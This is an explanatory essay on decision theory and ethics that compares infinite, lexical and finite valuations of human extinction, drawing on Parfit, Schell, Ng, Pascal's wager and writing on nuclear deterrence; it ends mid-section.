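# How bad is human extinction? Infinite, lexical and finite valuations, and why agreement with them rarely changes behaviour

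## What it means to put a value on extinction

Human extinction is the death of all humans with no successors who carry on human civilisation. Philosophers, economists and risk managers have discussed it mainly since 1945, when nuclear weapons gave humans a plausible means of causing it. They now also discuss engineered diseases, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence as possible causes. Most think extinction would be bad, but they disagree about how bad. The disagreement matters in practice because some things societies want may carry a small chance of extinction, and anyone deciding whether to take that chance needs some idea of how much humanity stands to lose.

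Some writers hold that extinction is infinitely bad. Others rank preventing it above every other aim. Still others think its badness is very large but finite, so a big enough benefit could justify a small risk of it. These positions sound alike in conversation but can lead to different choices.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best and the death of everyone is the worst, but Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between the two wars. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". He thought that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, which is ninety-nine times as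 large when measured in deaths.

Parfit's reason is what the last one per cent could go on to do. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the lesser war rebuild, nearly all of human history is still ahead of them, whereas extinction would prevent all of that future. He compared this possible history to a day, of which humanity has so far lived a fraction of a second.

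Parfit expected people with quite different values to agree with him about extinction. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of happiness, would point to the happiness that future people would never have. Others think the sum of happiness matters little and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. For them extinction is terrible because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries. Parfit's own example was non-religious ethics. He thought it had the most room to advance because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. Philosophers still argue over which of these losses makes extinction bad. Fanciullo, for instance, opposes recent theorists who count the existence of humanity as valuable in itself, apart from the welfare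 of future people.

The comparison supports a very large but finite value for extinction, since a billion years is finite. (The journalist Jonathan Schell had claimed two years earlier that the value was infinite.) Parfit's reasoning also depends on the survivors' recovery. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper that opens with the same comparison, supposes that recovery from the 99% war would take centuries, a tiny fraction of a billion years. If the survivors never rebuilt, however, the 99% war would already have caused most of the loss, and the additional loss from extinction would be much smaller than Parfit thought. Parfit gave no evidence for his claim about what most people believe, but psychologists have since tested it.

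### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Partly because survivors might never recover, writers on the subject use a broader term, existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several examples in which humans survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never return. An oppressive regime could take permanent control of the world, and most future people would live badly under it. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support at any one time.

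Someone who puts preventing extinction alone above every other aim has no special reason to fear a permanent tyranny, and might even have to welcome one if it made survival slightly more likely. If she gives the same priority to preventing existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny, she has to weigh the tyranny too.

Greaves also explains why the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is too crude a test. Humans might evolve into a different species or be replaced by beings they created, such as genetically enhanced people or artificial intelligence. If those successors were intelligent and sentient, she argues, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so decision-makers should be concerned about premature extinction.

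Not everyone accepts that premature extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Greaves mentions "person-affecting" approaches, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people and so have trouble counting the loss of people who never come to exist. Other views give reducing suffering a very strong priority over increasing happiness, and some people argue that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without us. Somebody who holds one of these views may still dread a permanent tyranny. A finite valuation can reflect doubts about how bad extinction would be, because a finite figure can be small, but infinite and lexical valuations can't.

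### Utility, expected value and continuity

To compare uncertain options, a decision-maker needs a probability for each possible outcome and a number for how good that outcome is, which decision theorists call a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how utilities can be found with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how far apart the three are for her, we can vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she finds it exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the lottery then gives her a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

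The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative sizes of differences are meaningful. The badness of extinction is therefore the difference in value between a world in which humanity goes on and one in which it dies out. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future this way, as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

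The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A fair coin toss that yields 10 units of value on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, one should prefer the option with the highest expected value. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices among lotteries fit the theory if and only if her preferences obey four axioms. She can compare any two options (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Her preference between two options does not depend on what they have in common (independence). The dispute about extinction is over the fourth axiom, continuity.

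If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B for certain. This means that any outcome, however bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. The holiday example relied on continuity, because if the traveller had found no odds at which the lottery was as good as Bangkok, Bangkok could not have been given a number on the scale.

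Many people reject continuity when they first meet it. They say they would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for $10. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, does not think this settles the matter. People who cross the street may not have death in mind at all, and their taking the risk does not show that refusing it would be irrational. He also offers a larger case. Let B be some fantastic state of society, let A be the same state with one extra minute of happy life for one person, and let C be an existential catastrophe. Continuity implies that a rational planner must be willing to gamble B for a chance of A, provided that C is improbable enough. Someone who worries about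 existential risk might well disagree.

### Three valuations and one technology

Let one unit be the value of a century of human life at its present level. Now suppose that a new technology brings a certain gain of 0.01 units, which is about what one year of human life is worth at that level, and that it adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The gain arrives whatever else happens. If D is the badness of extinction in units, adopting the technology changes expected value by

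0.01 − D/1,000,000

which is positive only when D is less than 0.01 divided by one in a million, or 10,000. The technology is worth having, then, only if extinction costs less than 10,000 units, the equivalent of a million years of human life as it is now.

On the finite valuation D is some definite number, and a gain G justifies an added risk p whenever

G > p × D, with D finite

Someone who holds this view should adopt the technology if she puts D below 10,000 and reject it if she puts D above. Her choice therefore depends mostly on her estimate of what the future holds. If extinction forfeited the whole of Parfit's billion years at the present level, D would be 10 million, and the expected loss from the added risk would be 10 units, a thousand times the gain. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, its future would be worth only about four units on the simplest model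 in *High risk, low reward*, far below the threshold, and she should adopt the technology. Finite values can also be expressed in money. Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, notes that Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called the figure very conservative.

The infinite valuation replaces the number with infinity:

D = ∞, so p × D = ∞ for every p above 0

One must therefore refuse the technology, even if the gain were a billion units or the risk one in a trillion. This is called swamping, where one infinite or huge term determines the result of the calculation whatever the other terms are.

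A millionth of infinity is infinity, and so is half of infinity. If humanity already runs some risk of extinction without the technology, using it and refusing it both have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing the totals no longer gives a reason to refuse. The case against the technology depends on looking at the added risk by itself. Ordinary expected utility theory avoids this problem by assigning every outcome a real number, which excludes infinity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. Some theorists allow infinite values but use "hyperreal" or "surreal" numbers, among which one infinite quantity can be half of another.

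The lexical valuation gets a similar verdict without any infinite number. Describe each option by a pair (s, w), where s is the probability that humanity survives and w is the expected value of everything else. Option X is then better than option Y when

s(X) > s(Y), or s(X) = s(Y) and w(X) > w(Y)

Lexical valuations are named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only when the first letters match. They also require refusing the technology, because it lowers s, the chance of survival, by one in a million, and the gain of 0.01 would count only between options with equal chances of survival. Unlike the plain infinite sum, the lexical rule ranks a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as better than an even chance of it. Lexical utilities satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity (Stefánsson 2024, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model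 of the precautionary principle*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, breaks the same axiom.

The practical difference between these views is continuity. If D is finite and above zero, the technology is exactly as good as doing without it at some level of risk. That level is one in a million if D is 10,000 and one in a billion if D is 10 million. The infinite and lexical valuations have no such level above zero.

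### Value, decision rule and motivation

People often conflate three questions about extinction: how bad it is, what rule should govern choices that might cause it, and whether someone who accepts an answer is motivated by it.

Whether someone accepts the technology depends on her decision rule as well as her figure for D. Suppose two people both put D at 10 million units. One maximises expected value and refuses. The other has a risk threshold, which means she ignores any danger with a probability below a set level, in her case one in 100,000, and she accepts. A third person might put D at only 5,000 units, so that accepting has the higher expected value, and still refuse because of the precautionary principle. That principle has no agreed definition, but it generally means erring on the side of caution even when doing so lowers expected utility. Someone's choice alone therefore doesn't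 show whether she thinks extinction is infinitely bad or a minor matter.

Stefánsson shows formally that a planner can value outcomes that are certain on a smooth scale of social welfare, with no infinite drop anywhere, and still rank gambles in a way that violates continuity. A person can therefore hold the lexical valuation, which gives priority to reducing extinction risk when making choices, without claiming that extinction is infinitely bad. They could have reasons for that priority other than the size of the loss.

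Whether someone can accept a valuation without acting on it depends partly on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" theory, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On this theory, someone who says that no gain could justify any added risk of extinction, but freely adopts a technology that she knows adds to that risk, does not have the preference she claims to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, which helps to explain choices but is not identical to them. On that view, she may be sincere and still fail to act on her preference.

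A person's stated concern about extinction can differ from her felt concern. Stated concern is what she says about how bad or important extinction is, and felt concern is the worry, attention and motivation she has when nobody has prompted her. A questionnaire can record that she calls extinction the worst thing that could happen, but finding out whether she ever thinks about it unprompted would take other evidence, such as how she spends her time and money or what she worries about. Her answer could be right even if she never worries about extinction, because the value of D does not depend on how often she thinks about it.

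## Arguments that extinction is infinitely bad

The best-known case for an infinite valuation comes from Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), written during the nuclear arms race, when the world had some fifty thousand warheads. The book describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do to people, crops and the atmosphere. Schell thought that nobody knew enough to be sure whether such a war would cause extinction, and he argued that a possible extinction should therefore count for as much as a certain one.

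### From possible to certain extinction

Schell's argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary risks threaten some human purposes and leave others standing, but extinction would end all of them for ever.
2. The stake in any risk of extinction is therefore, "humanly speaking, infinite".
3. A fraction of infinity is still infinity, so even a small probability of extinction carries an infinite expected loss.
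4. We must therefore deal with nuclear weapons as though we knew for certain that their use would end the species.

Schell supported the first step by separating two losses that nuclear extinction would cause together. In one imagined catastrophe, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million alive on a habitable planet. In the other, a substance released into the environment sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species gradually dies out although no one's life is shortened. Schell called the loss of all future generations a "second death". Parfit described much the same loss by comparing two wars, although his reasoning gives it a finite size.

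The step from "all human purposes" to "infinite" is the weak one. A woman who loses all her savings still loses a finite sum. Extinction could likewise end every human purpose and be a finite loss, if those purposes would have ended anyway after some billions of years. Schell himself hedged the claim. He called the infinity a "mathematical analogy" and wrote that, on an objective view, human extinction might be an evolutionary setback no greater than the end of the dinosaurs. Perhaps he meant that people make all their comparisons from inside human life and so have nothing to compare its end with. That would make extinction hard to measure against other losses but not infinitely bad, and the arithmetic in the third step works only for infinite quantities.

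The fourth step also undermines Schell's own case for action. If a possible extinction and a certain one are morally the same, a treaty that cuts the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a million achieves nothing. But Schell wanted governments to act without delay to withdraw the threat, which makes sense only if a lower probability of extinction is better than a higher one.

He also argued in the same passage that nobody who loses this gamble will get a second chance. That is a good reason for caution even if extinction is only finitely bad. But people often accept small risks of irreversible loss, including the loss of their own lives, so irreversibility alone doesn't rule out every gamble.

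The argument multiplies any probability of extinction by infinity, so evidence about that probability barely affects its conclusion. The applied mathematician and peace activist Brian Martin attacked Schell's evidence in *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983). Schell had imagined a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States, but the whole Soviet arsenal probably came to about 7,500 megatons. He had also relied on studies of ozone loss that assumed very large warheads, which both superpowers were replacing with smaller ones that put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Martin estimated that the direct effects of a nuclear war could kill at most about 500 million people, and that famine and economic breakdown could conceivably kill several hundred million more, leaving some four billion alive. He did mention recent work by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, though, who had found that smoke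 from burning cities and forests might block sunlight for months and destroy a season's crops.

Whether Martin or Schell was right on these points matters a great deal on a finite valuation but hardly at all on an infinite one. The third step requires only a remote possibility of extinction, and Martin regarded extinction from nuclear war as a remote possibility.

### Pascal's wager and the catastrophe principle

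This reasoning is much older than nuclear weapons. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal used it to argue that a rational person should "wager for God", meaning adopt a way of life that fosters religious belief. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) reconstructs the argument from three premises. First, rationality requires you to give God's existence some probability above zero. Second, your reward is infinite if God exists and you have wagered for him, while every other outcome has a finite value. Third, rationality requires you to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Any probability above zero, however small, gives wagering for God an infinite expected utility, so you should wager for God.

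Environmental and technological risks have produced a negative version of this argument. The philosopher Neil Manson calls it the "catastrophe argument" and regards it as an extreme instance of the precautionary principle. Nelson (2009), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes him as seeing "a strong similarity" between it and Pascal's wager. According to a set of online notes on Manson's framework, *Precautionary Principle*, a rule of this kind has a damage condition, which sets how bad the possible outcome must be, and a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence there must be for it. The knowledge condition can range from mere possibility to a prediction by a model. Combine catastrophic damage with mere possibility and the rule demands a remedy for any disaster that nobody can rule out. The companion notes, *Pascal's Wager*, set the two arguments out in the same kind of decision table:

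| Choice | If the possibility is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | finite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite |
| Impose the remedy | finite | finite |
| Do nothing | −∞ | finite |

Others have used similar reasoning. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* mentions a proposal to ban DNA research because it might create bacteria that wipe out humanity, which the proposal's supporters considered infinitely bad. Stephen Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* gives Pascal-style reasons of self-interest to people unmoved by ethical appeals for precaution. His argument doesn't require them to believe the uncertain models that predict a global catastrophe. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* adds a plausibility threshold, so that far-fetched dangers, such as a particle collider making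 a black hole, can be ignored.

Pascal had to persuade unbelievers to give God's existence a probability above zero. Schell's task was easier here, because he could point to the warheads as evidence that extinction was possible. But Pascal could take his infinity from the Christian promise of eternal happiness, and Schell had no comparable authority for an infinite human future. Anyone who wants to repair Schell's second step has to show that such a future is at stake.

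### Ng's test for an infinite future

In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?* (1991), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that the answer depends on whether humanity's expected welfare, added up over all future time, is infinite or finite. His examples were nuclear power, environmental protection and genetic engineering. An extremely cautious society, as he defined it, refuses anything that may reduce humanity's chance of survival, however large the finite gain. A very cautious society accepts a small risk, but only for a large gain.

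To calculate it, he multiplied the total welfare of everyone alive at each moment by the probability that humanity survives until then, and summed the results:

EW = ∫₀^∞ P(t) W(t) dt

Here P(t) is the probability of surviving until time t and W(t) is welfare at that time. Ng supposed that the risk of extinction stays constant at a rate r per year, so that P(t) = e^(−rt). Humanity's life expectancy is then 1/r. At a risk of 0.1% a year it is 1,000 years, with an even chance of lasting 693. If welfare starts at W₀ and grows at a constant rate i, the integral becomes

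EW = W₀ ∫₀^∞ e^((i−r)t) dt = W₀/(r − i), when r is greater than i

When i is greater than r, growth outpaces the danger and the integral is infinite. (It is infinite when they are equal, too, since the quantity being summed never declines.)

Ng guessed that r was about 0.01% a year. World population was growing by more than 1% a year, and income per person was also growing. Taken at face value, these figures make expected welfare infinite, which implies that everyone should be extremely cautious.

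In the technology example, the verdict depends heavily on how welfare growth compares with r. The technology is worth having only if the loss from extinction is less than 10,000 units, where a unit is a century of present life. If r is 0.01% and welfare does not grow, the expected future is worth 10,000 years of present life, or 100 units, and the technology is well worth having. If welfare grows at 0.0099% a year, the expected future is worth a million years, or 10,000 units, and the technology's expected gain only equals its expected loss. If welfare grows at 0.01% a year, the value is infinite, and no finite gain could justify any risk. The last two growth rates differ by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and the value is infinite only if the growth continues for ever.

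Ng thought no positive growth rate could last for ever. At 1% a year, the population would multiply by about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ in 20,000 years. Human bodies alone would then use up all the mass within 20,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could have travelled. More time doesn't help, because the population grows faster than the mass within reach. If matter is spread roughly evenly through space, doubling the time multiplies the reachable mass by eight, since volume increases with the cube of distance. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 years multiplies the population by about 1.6 × 10⁴³. Even at a growth rate of 0.001% or less, the population would eventually outgrow the reachable mass.

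Ng argued that making each person's life better and better could not increase welfare without limit, because a human brain can enjoy only so much, whatever its surroundings. Genetic engineering might one day raise that ceiling by a factor of a million or even a trillion, but a greater capacity for happiness would eventually require bigger brains, and the limit on mass would restrict their size.

His conclusion follows if both limits hold. Suppose that welfare can grow no faster than the mass within reach, and so no faster than the cube of time. The relevant integral is then

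∫₀^∞ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

which is very large when r is small, but finite. Ng concluded that humanity should be very cautious and has no duty to be extremely cautious. He also allowed for an intermediate case. If only a transformation of human nature could make expected welfare infinite, humanity should be extremely cautious about everything except the measures that might bring that transformation about, where being very cautious would do.

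### The paradox of partial concern

Ng had a further reason to want a finite answer. Most people care about future generations, but not as much as they care about their own. Suppose that the present generation would give up one unit of its own welfare to provide N units for the future, where N is more than one but not infinite. It therefore gives future welfare a weight of 1/N. If the welfare of the future is infinite, its weighted value is

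(1/N) × ∞ = ∞

for every finite N. A generation that cares about the future a millionth as much as it cares about itself must therefore treat risks of extinction exactly as a perfectly impartial generation would. Its bias towards itself makes no difference to those decisions, though it still affects how much the generation will sacrifice for certain benefits to its grandchildren.

The present generation might try to put its bias into practice by setting a rate at which it trades risk for welfare. For example, it might accept a 0.1% chance of destroying the future in return for five units of welfare now. Ng showed that this is inconsistent with its other choices. Suppose that it also gives up one unit whenever doing so provides ten for the future. It could turn down the gamble, losing five units, and cancel six of these one-unit sacrifices, which would take 60 units from the future. The present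 would then be one unit better off. The future would be better off too, because it would lose 60 units but regain a 0.1% chance of an infinite amount. As long as both rates are finite, some such exchange would benefit both sides.

Ng rejected the possible reply that if the future is infinite anyway, nothing finite we do for it matters, and N might as well be infinite. He argued that the infinity comes from adding up finite amounts over endless time. No generation has infinite welfare of its own, so a small sacrifice today would be worth making if it greatly improved the lives of the next three generations. He also considered giving present welfare absolute priority and using future welfare only to break ties, but he thought any such lexical ordering irrational.

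The paradox disappears if the loss from extinction is finite. If that loss is 10 million units, the technology's expected loss is a thousand times its gain. A generation that gives the future a thousandth of the weight it gives itself would be indifferent, and one that cares less would accept the technology. People may not want that result, since it lets a selfish generation gamble with everyone who comes after it. The paradox shows that concern for an infinite future can't be partial, but not that the future is finite.

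### A small credence in an endless future

Ng's physical argument may be right about how the world probably is, but an expected value has to include the ways he could be wrong. Let q be the probability that humanity's future contains infinite welfare, and let F be its value if it does not. Then

EW = (1 − q) × F + q × ∞ = ∞

for every q above zero. Ng's case for a finite expected value therefore requires complete certainty, and his own paper doesn't claim it. Asked whether the universe is a closed system, in which the second law of thermodynamics would guarantee an end, Ng wrote that nobody could give a definite answer.

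His choice of a constant extinction rate also matters, because a constant rate, however low, makes the probability of surviving for ever exactly zero. If the risk instead started at 0.01% a year and halved every thousand years, the total risk would be finite and the chance of surviving for ever would be about 87%. Expected total welfare would then be infinite even if welfare only stayed level. Ng considered a survival curve somewhat like this, in which humanity passes through a dangerous period and is fairly safe afterwards. He preferred the constant rate because he saw no strong enough reason to expect the danger to fall. That is a fair reason to think the falling curve unlikely, but a poor reason to give it a probability of zero.

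Many philosophers hold that a rational person should never give zero probability to anything that could be true, a requirement known as regularity. Hájek reports the argument that giving a possibility zero probability is dogmatic, because no later evidence could change the person's mind. An endless human future involves no contradiction, so by this standard everyone should give it a probability above zero.

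However, Hájek and Jackson point out that the standard mathematics of probability cannot always satisfy regularity. A radium atom might decay at exactly noon, but the probability that it does is zero, because it could decay at any of a continuous infinity of instants. Some theorists give such events an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. An infinitesimal multiplied by an infinity can be finite, so someone whose credence in an endless future was infinitesimal could escape the argument. Someone could also escape it by setting a risk threshold and treating any chance below it as zero.

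The chance of an endless future doesn't seem to be like the chance of an atom decaying at one precise instant. It depends on open questions in cosmology and on what future people learn to do, and most people would give such things ordinary small probabilities. If the chance is one of these, the reply to Ng succeeds and expected welfare is infinite after all. But almost every option anyone could choose then has infinite expected welfare, which makes the infinity much less useful to someone like Schell.

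### When every option is infinitely bad

If humanity already runs some risk of extinction, say one in a thousand, then refusing the technology and adopting it both have an expected value of minus infinity. Subtracting one from the other doesn't help, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Every option that leaves some chance of extinction has the same expected value, so a programme that would halve the existing risk ranks no higher than a scheme that would multiply it by a hundred. Valuing extinction at minus infinity was supposed to forbid every gamble with it, but gives no reason to prefer a smaller risk to a larger one.

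Hájek found the corresponding flaw in Pascal's wager. Instead of wagering for God, you could toss a coin and do so only if it lands heads. This "mixed strategy" has an expected utility of

½ × ∞ + ½ × (something finite) = ∞

which is just as good as wagering for God outright. So is wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Hájek went further: whatever you do, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway. You might go and have a beer, and the expected utility of that is infinite as well. Every action turns out equally good and practical reasoning is useless, which Hájek took to refute either decision theory or this simple use of infinite utility in it. The insensitivity to probability that gave the wager its force thus also destroys it.

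An infinite loss makes any mixture of options as bad as the worst one, the reverse of Pascal's case, where any mixture is as good as the best. If refusing the technology reduced the risk of extinction to zero, and a committee tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt it, the expected value of the toss would be minus infinity, as bad as adopting the technology outright. A one-in-a-million chance of adopting it would be no better. A perfectly safe option would still rank above the others, but no policy reduces the chance of extinction to zero, and no committee can be certain that its successors will keep to its decision.

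Bradley Monton defends Pascal in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*. Roughly, he argues that someone whose coin comes up tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss it again. If she keeps doing so, she will almost surely end up wagering for God. A committee whose coin toss favoured adopting a dangerous technology could likewise keep tossing until the result favoured refusing. But this helps only if refusing has a better expected value than adopting. Once there is a background risk, refusing has no such advantage, so the committee has no reason to toss again.

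Hájek and Jackson report a simpler response, by Jackson and Rogers. Anyone should prefer a 0.9 chance of an infinite good to a 0.1 chance of it. Likewise, a 10% chance of extinction is surely better than a 90% chance. If so, the number that represents the value of extinction must change when we multiply it by a probability, and ordinary ∞ does not.

### Rival infinities and nuclear deterrence

Even when one option looks safe, there may be an infinite value on the other side. Pascal's critics have long pointed out that another god might exist and punish those who believe in Pascal's. The rival infinity need not come from a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention pleasure machines that offer infinite utility whatever one believes. According to the notes on his work, Manson also used the objection about other gods against the catastrophe principle.

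The equivalent for extinction is that an attempt to prevent it might cause it. A ban on genetic engineering might leave humanity without a defence against some future disease. A ban on nuclear power might make extreme climate change more likely. These scenarios may be far-fetched, but they are possible, which is all the catastrophe principle required. Martin noted that Schell's plea applied equally to biological warfare, genetic engineering and ecological change, some of which he suspected were more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Each danger would have an infinite expected loss, so a government with a limited budget could not use expected losses to decide between them.

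Ng assumed that welfare is positive at every moment. But someone who gives a small probability to an endless future of misery, perhaps under a permanent tyranny, has to add a negative infinity to the positive one. The expected value of humanity's survival is then undefined, and so is the badness of extinction.

Nuclear deterrence, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons in order to threaten retaliation, was the practical question behind much of this debate. According to Hájek and Jackson, Anthony Kenny gave worldwide nuclear war an infinitely negative utility in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). But calling the war infinitely bad doesn't settle whether to keep the weapons, since both sides could appeal to the same disaster. As Kenny described the debate, some people wanted to get rid of the weapons because no sane or moral war could use them, while others wanted to keep and modernise them as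 the only safe way to prevent a war that everyone agreed would be the ultimate disaster.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a superpower deciding whether to practise nuclear deterrence must choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. He thought that neither maximising expected utility nor "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, could plausibly be applied to such a choice. He proposed a new principle for these cases and concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

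An infinite valuation would settle Kavka's problem only if giving up deterrence removed all chance of a nuclear war that ends humanity. The superpower should then give it up and accept domination, which would be only finitely bad. But other countries would still have nuclear weapons, and the disarmed power might rebuild its own in a crisis. Both options would therefore carry some chance of extinction, which would make both infinitely bad. Someone who feared that domination might become a permanent worldwide tyranny might call that infinitely bad too.

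McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka's without using infinity. He thought it of the utmost moral importance that future generations exist, so he held that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination. He still had to compare probabilities, and argued that if the United States gave up nuclear weapons and relied on non-nuclear defence, the chance of nuclear war would fall and the chance of Soviet domination would not rise by significantly more. Unilateral nuclear disarmament would then be better than deterrence as it stood, although something else, such as a minimal arsenal, might be better still. McMahan conceded that the argument would be less likely to work if deterrence carried only a very low probability of nuclear war, because disarming could then do little to reduce it. Schell could not consistently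 make that concession, because his reasoning gives a low probability the same importance as a high one.

### Repairs

Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad needs a way to compare infinite losses in order to choose between options. One way is to use the mathematician John Conway's "surreal" numbers, which include the ordinary numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. Hájek applies them to Pascal's wager. Conway built each number from two sets of earlier numbers, with everything in the left set smaller than everything in the right. For zero, both sets are empty. The first infinite number, ω (omega), has all the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in its left set and nothing in its right. The usual arithmetic applies to ω, so ω/2 and ω − 1 are both less than ω.

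Let extinction have a value of −ω, and keep the background risk of one in a thousand. The expected values in the technology example are then

refuse: −0.001ω

adopt: 0.01 − 0.001001ω

Adopting is worse, because a millionth of ω is still infinite and exceeds any finite gain. The options no longer tie, and a large risk of extinction is worse than a small one. Mixed strategies rank between the pure ones.

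Surreal numbers allow one exception. If the technology added an infinitesimal risk of 0.001/ω, the expected loss would be 0.001 units, and the gain of 0.01 would justify the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could hold such a credence, and no risk assessment has ever produced one. For ordinary probabilities, any added risk of extinction is still too much.

Hájek thought repairs of this kind were unfaithful to Pascal's theology, because Pascal held that salvation is the best thing possible and that adding one to infinity changes nothing, whereas ω + 1 is greater than ω. No such doctrine applies to extinction. An extinction that follows a century of torture is worse than a painless one, so it is an advantage if a number system can represent the difference. But no facts determine which infinite number to assign to extinction. One person could put extinction at −ω and a permanent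 tyranny at −ω², and another could reverse them. They would then disagree about any choice that reduced one of these risks by increasing the other, and surreal arithmetic could not settle the disagreement.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, avoids special numbers by working with ratios. His basic quantity compares two outcomes, A and B, from a base point Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

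An outcome's relative utility measures how far it lies from extinction, the base point, towards survival without the technology. Extinction scores 0 and survival without the technology scores 1. A gamble that ends in survival with probability s, and otherwise in extinction, scores s. Survival with the technology's benefits also scores 1, because a gain of 0.01 is zero as a fraction of an infinite gap. Refusing the technology therefore scores 0.999 and adopting it scores 0.998999. Bartha claims that relative utilities remove both of the main objections to infinite values in Pascal's wager, the conflict with decision theory and the problem of mixed strategies. In the extinction case, they do so by ranking options only by the probability of survival, so the technology's benefits don't affect the score.

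Hájek also discusses a method that fits Ng's picture of finite welfare going on for ever. It averages welfare over longer and longer periods, instead of adding it up, and takes the value the average approaches. Humanity surviving for ever at a constant level would score 1. Humanity dying out next year would score 0, and so would humanity dying out after a billion good years, because any finite period adds nothing to an average over infinite time. A policy that delayed extinction by a million years would therefore have no value. With Ng's constant risk, the probability of surviving for ever is zero, so all policies tie again, at zero.

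The most direct repair is to compare probabilities instead of the infinite totals. George Schlesinger proposed this for Pascal's wager, arguing that among options with the same infinite expectation, we should choose the one most likely to win the prize. For extinction, that means choosing the option with the lowest probability of extinction. Schlesinger offered the rule as a tie-breaker, but if every option carries some risk of extinction, all the options tie and the rule determines every choice.

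Nelson's study of nuclear disarmament uses a similar rule. He modelled conventional wars and nuclear catastrophes as occurring at certain average rates, and found that if a nuclear catastrophe is infinitely bad, keeping the weapons and abolishing them both have infinite expected harm. He suggested choosing the policy with the longer expected time until "doomsday", and comparing the finite harm from conventional war only if these times are equal. Suppose that an armed world faces a 1% risk of nuclear catastrophe each year, a disarmed world faces 0.5%, and disarming carries a one-off risk of 10%. The expected time is 100 years with the weapons and 0.9/0.005, or 180 years, without them, so under this rule the world should disarm. If the one-off risk were 60%, the second figure would be 80 years and the world should keep the weapons.

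Neither result depends on how many conventional wars nuclear weapons deter. In Nelson's model, that number matters a good deal if nuclear catastrophes are finitely bad, but if they are infinitely bad, it can only break an exact tie. Nelson acknowledged a strong temptation to trade off the two considerations when both expected times are much longer than a human life and the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty.

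Hájek gives Pascal's wager the same structure, with two kinds of value, "heavenly" and "earthly". Any increase in expected heavenly value, however small, outranks any increase in expected earthly value, which counts only when the heavenly values are equal. For extinction, the chance of survival, s, replaces the heavenly value, and the value of everything else, w, replaces the earthly value. With the background risk, refusing the technology gives s = 0.999 and w = 0, and adopting it gives s = 0.998999 and w = 0.01. Refusing has the higher s, so it ranks higher regardless of w.

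This is the lexical valuation. It is stricter than the surreal version because even an infinitesimal difference in s would decide the choice. Someone who started from Schell's infinite stake and ranks options this way to avoid ties is no longer using infinity to choose. They are relying on the claim that survival comes first, and the infinite stake was the only reason given for that claim.

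## Ranking extinction above every other loss

Someone who holds the lexical valuation can describe each option by an ordered pair

(r, w)

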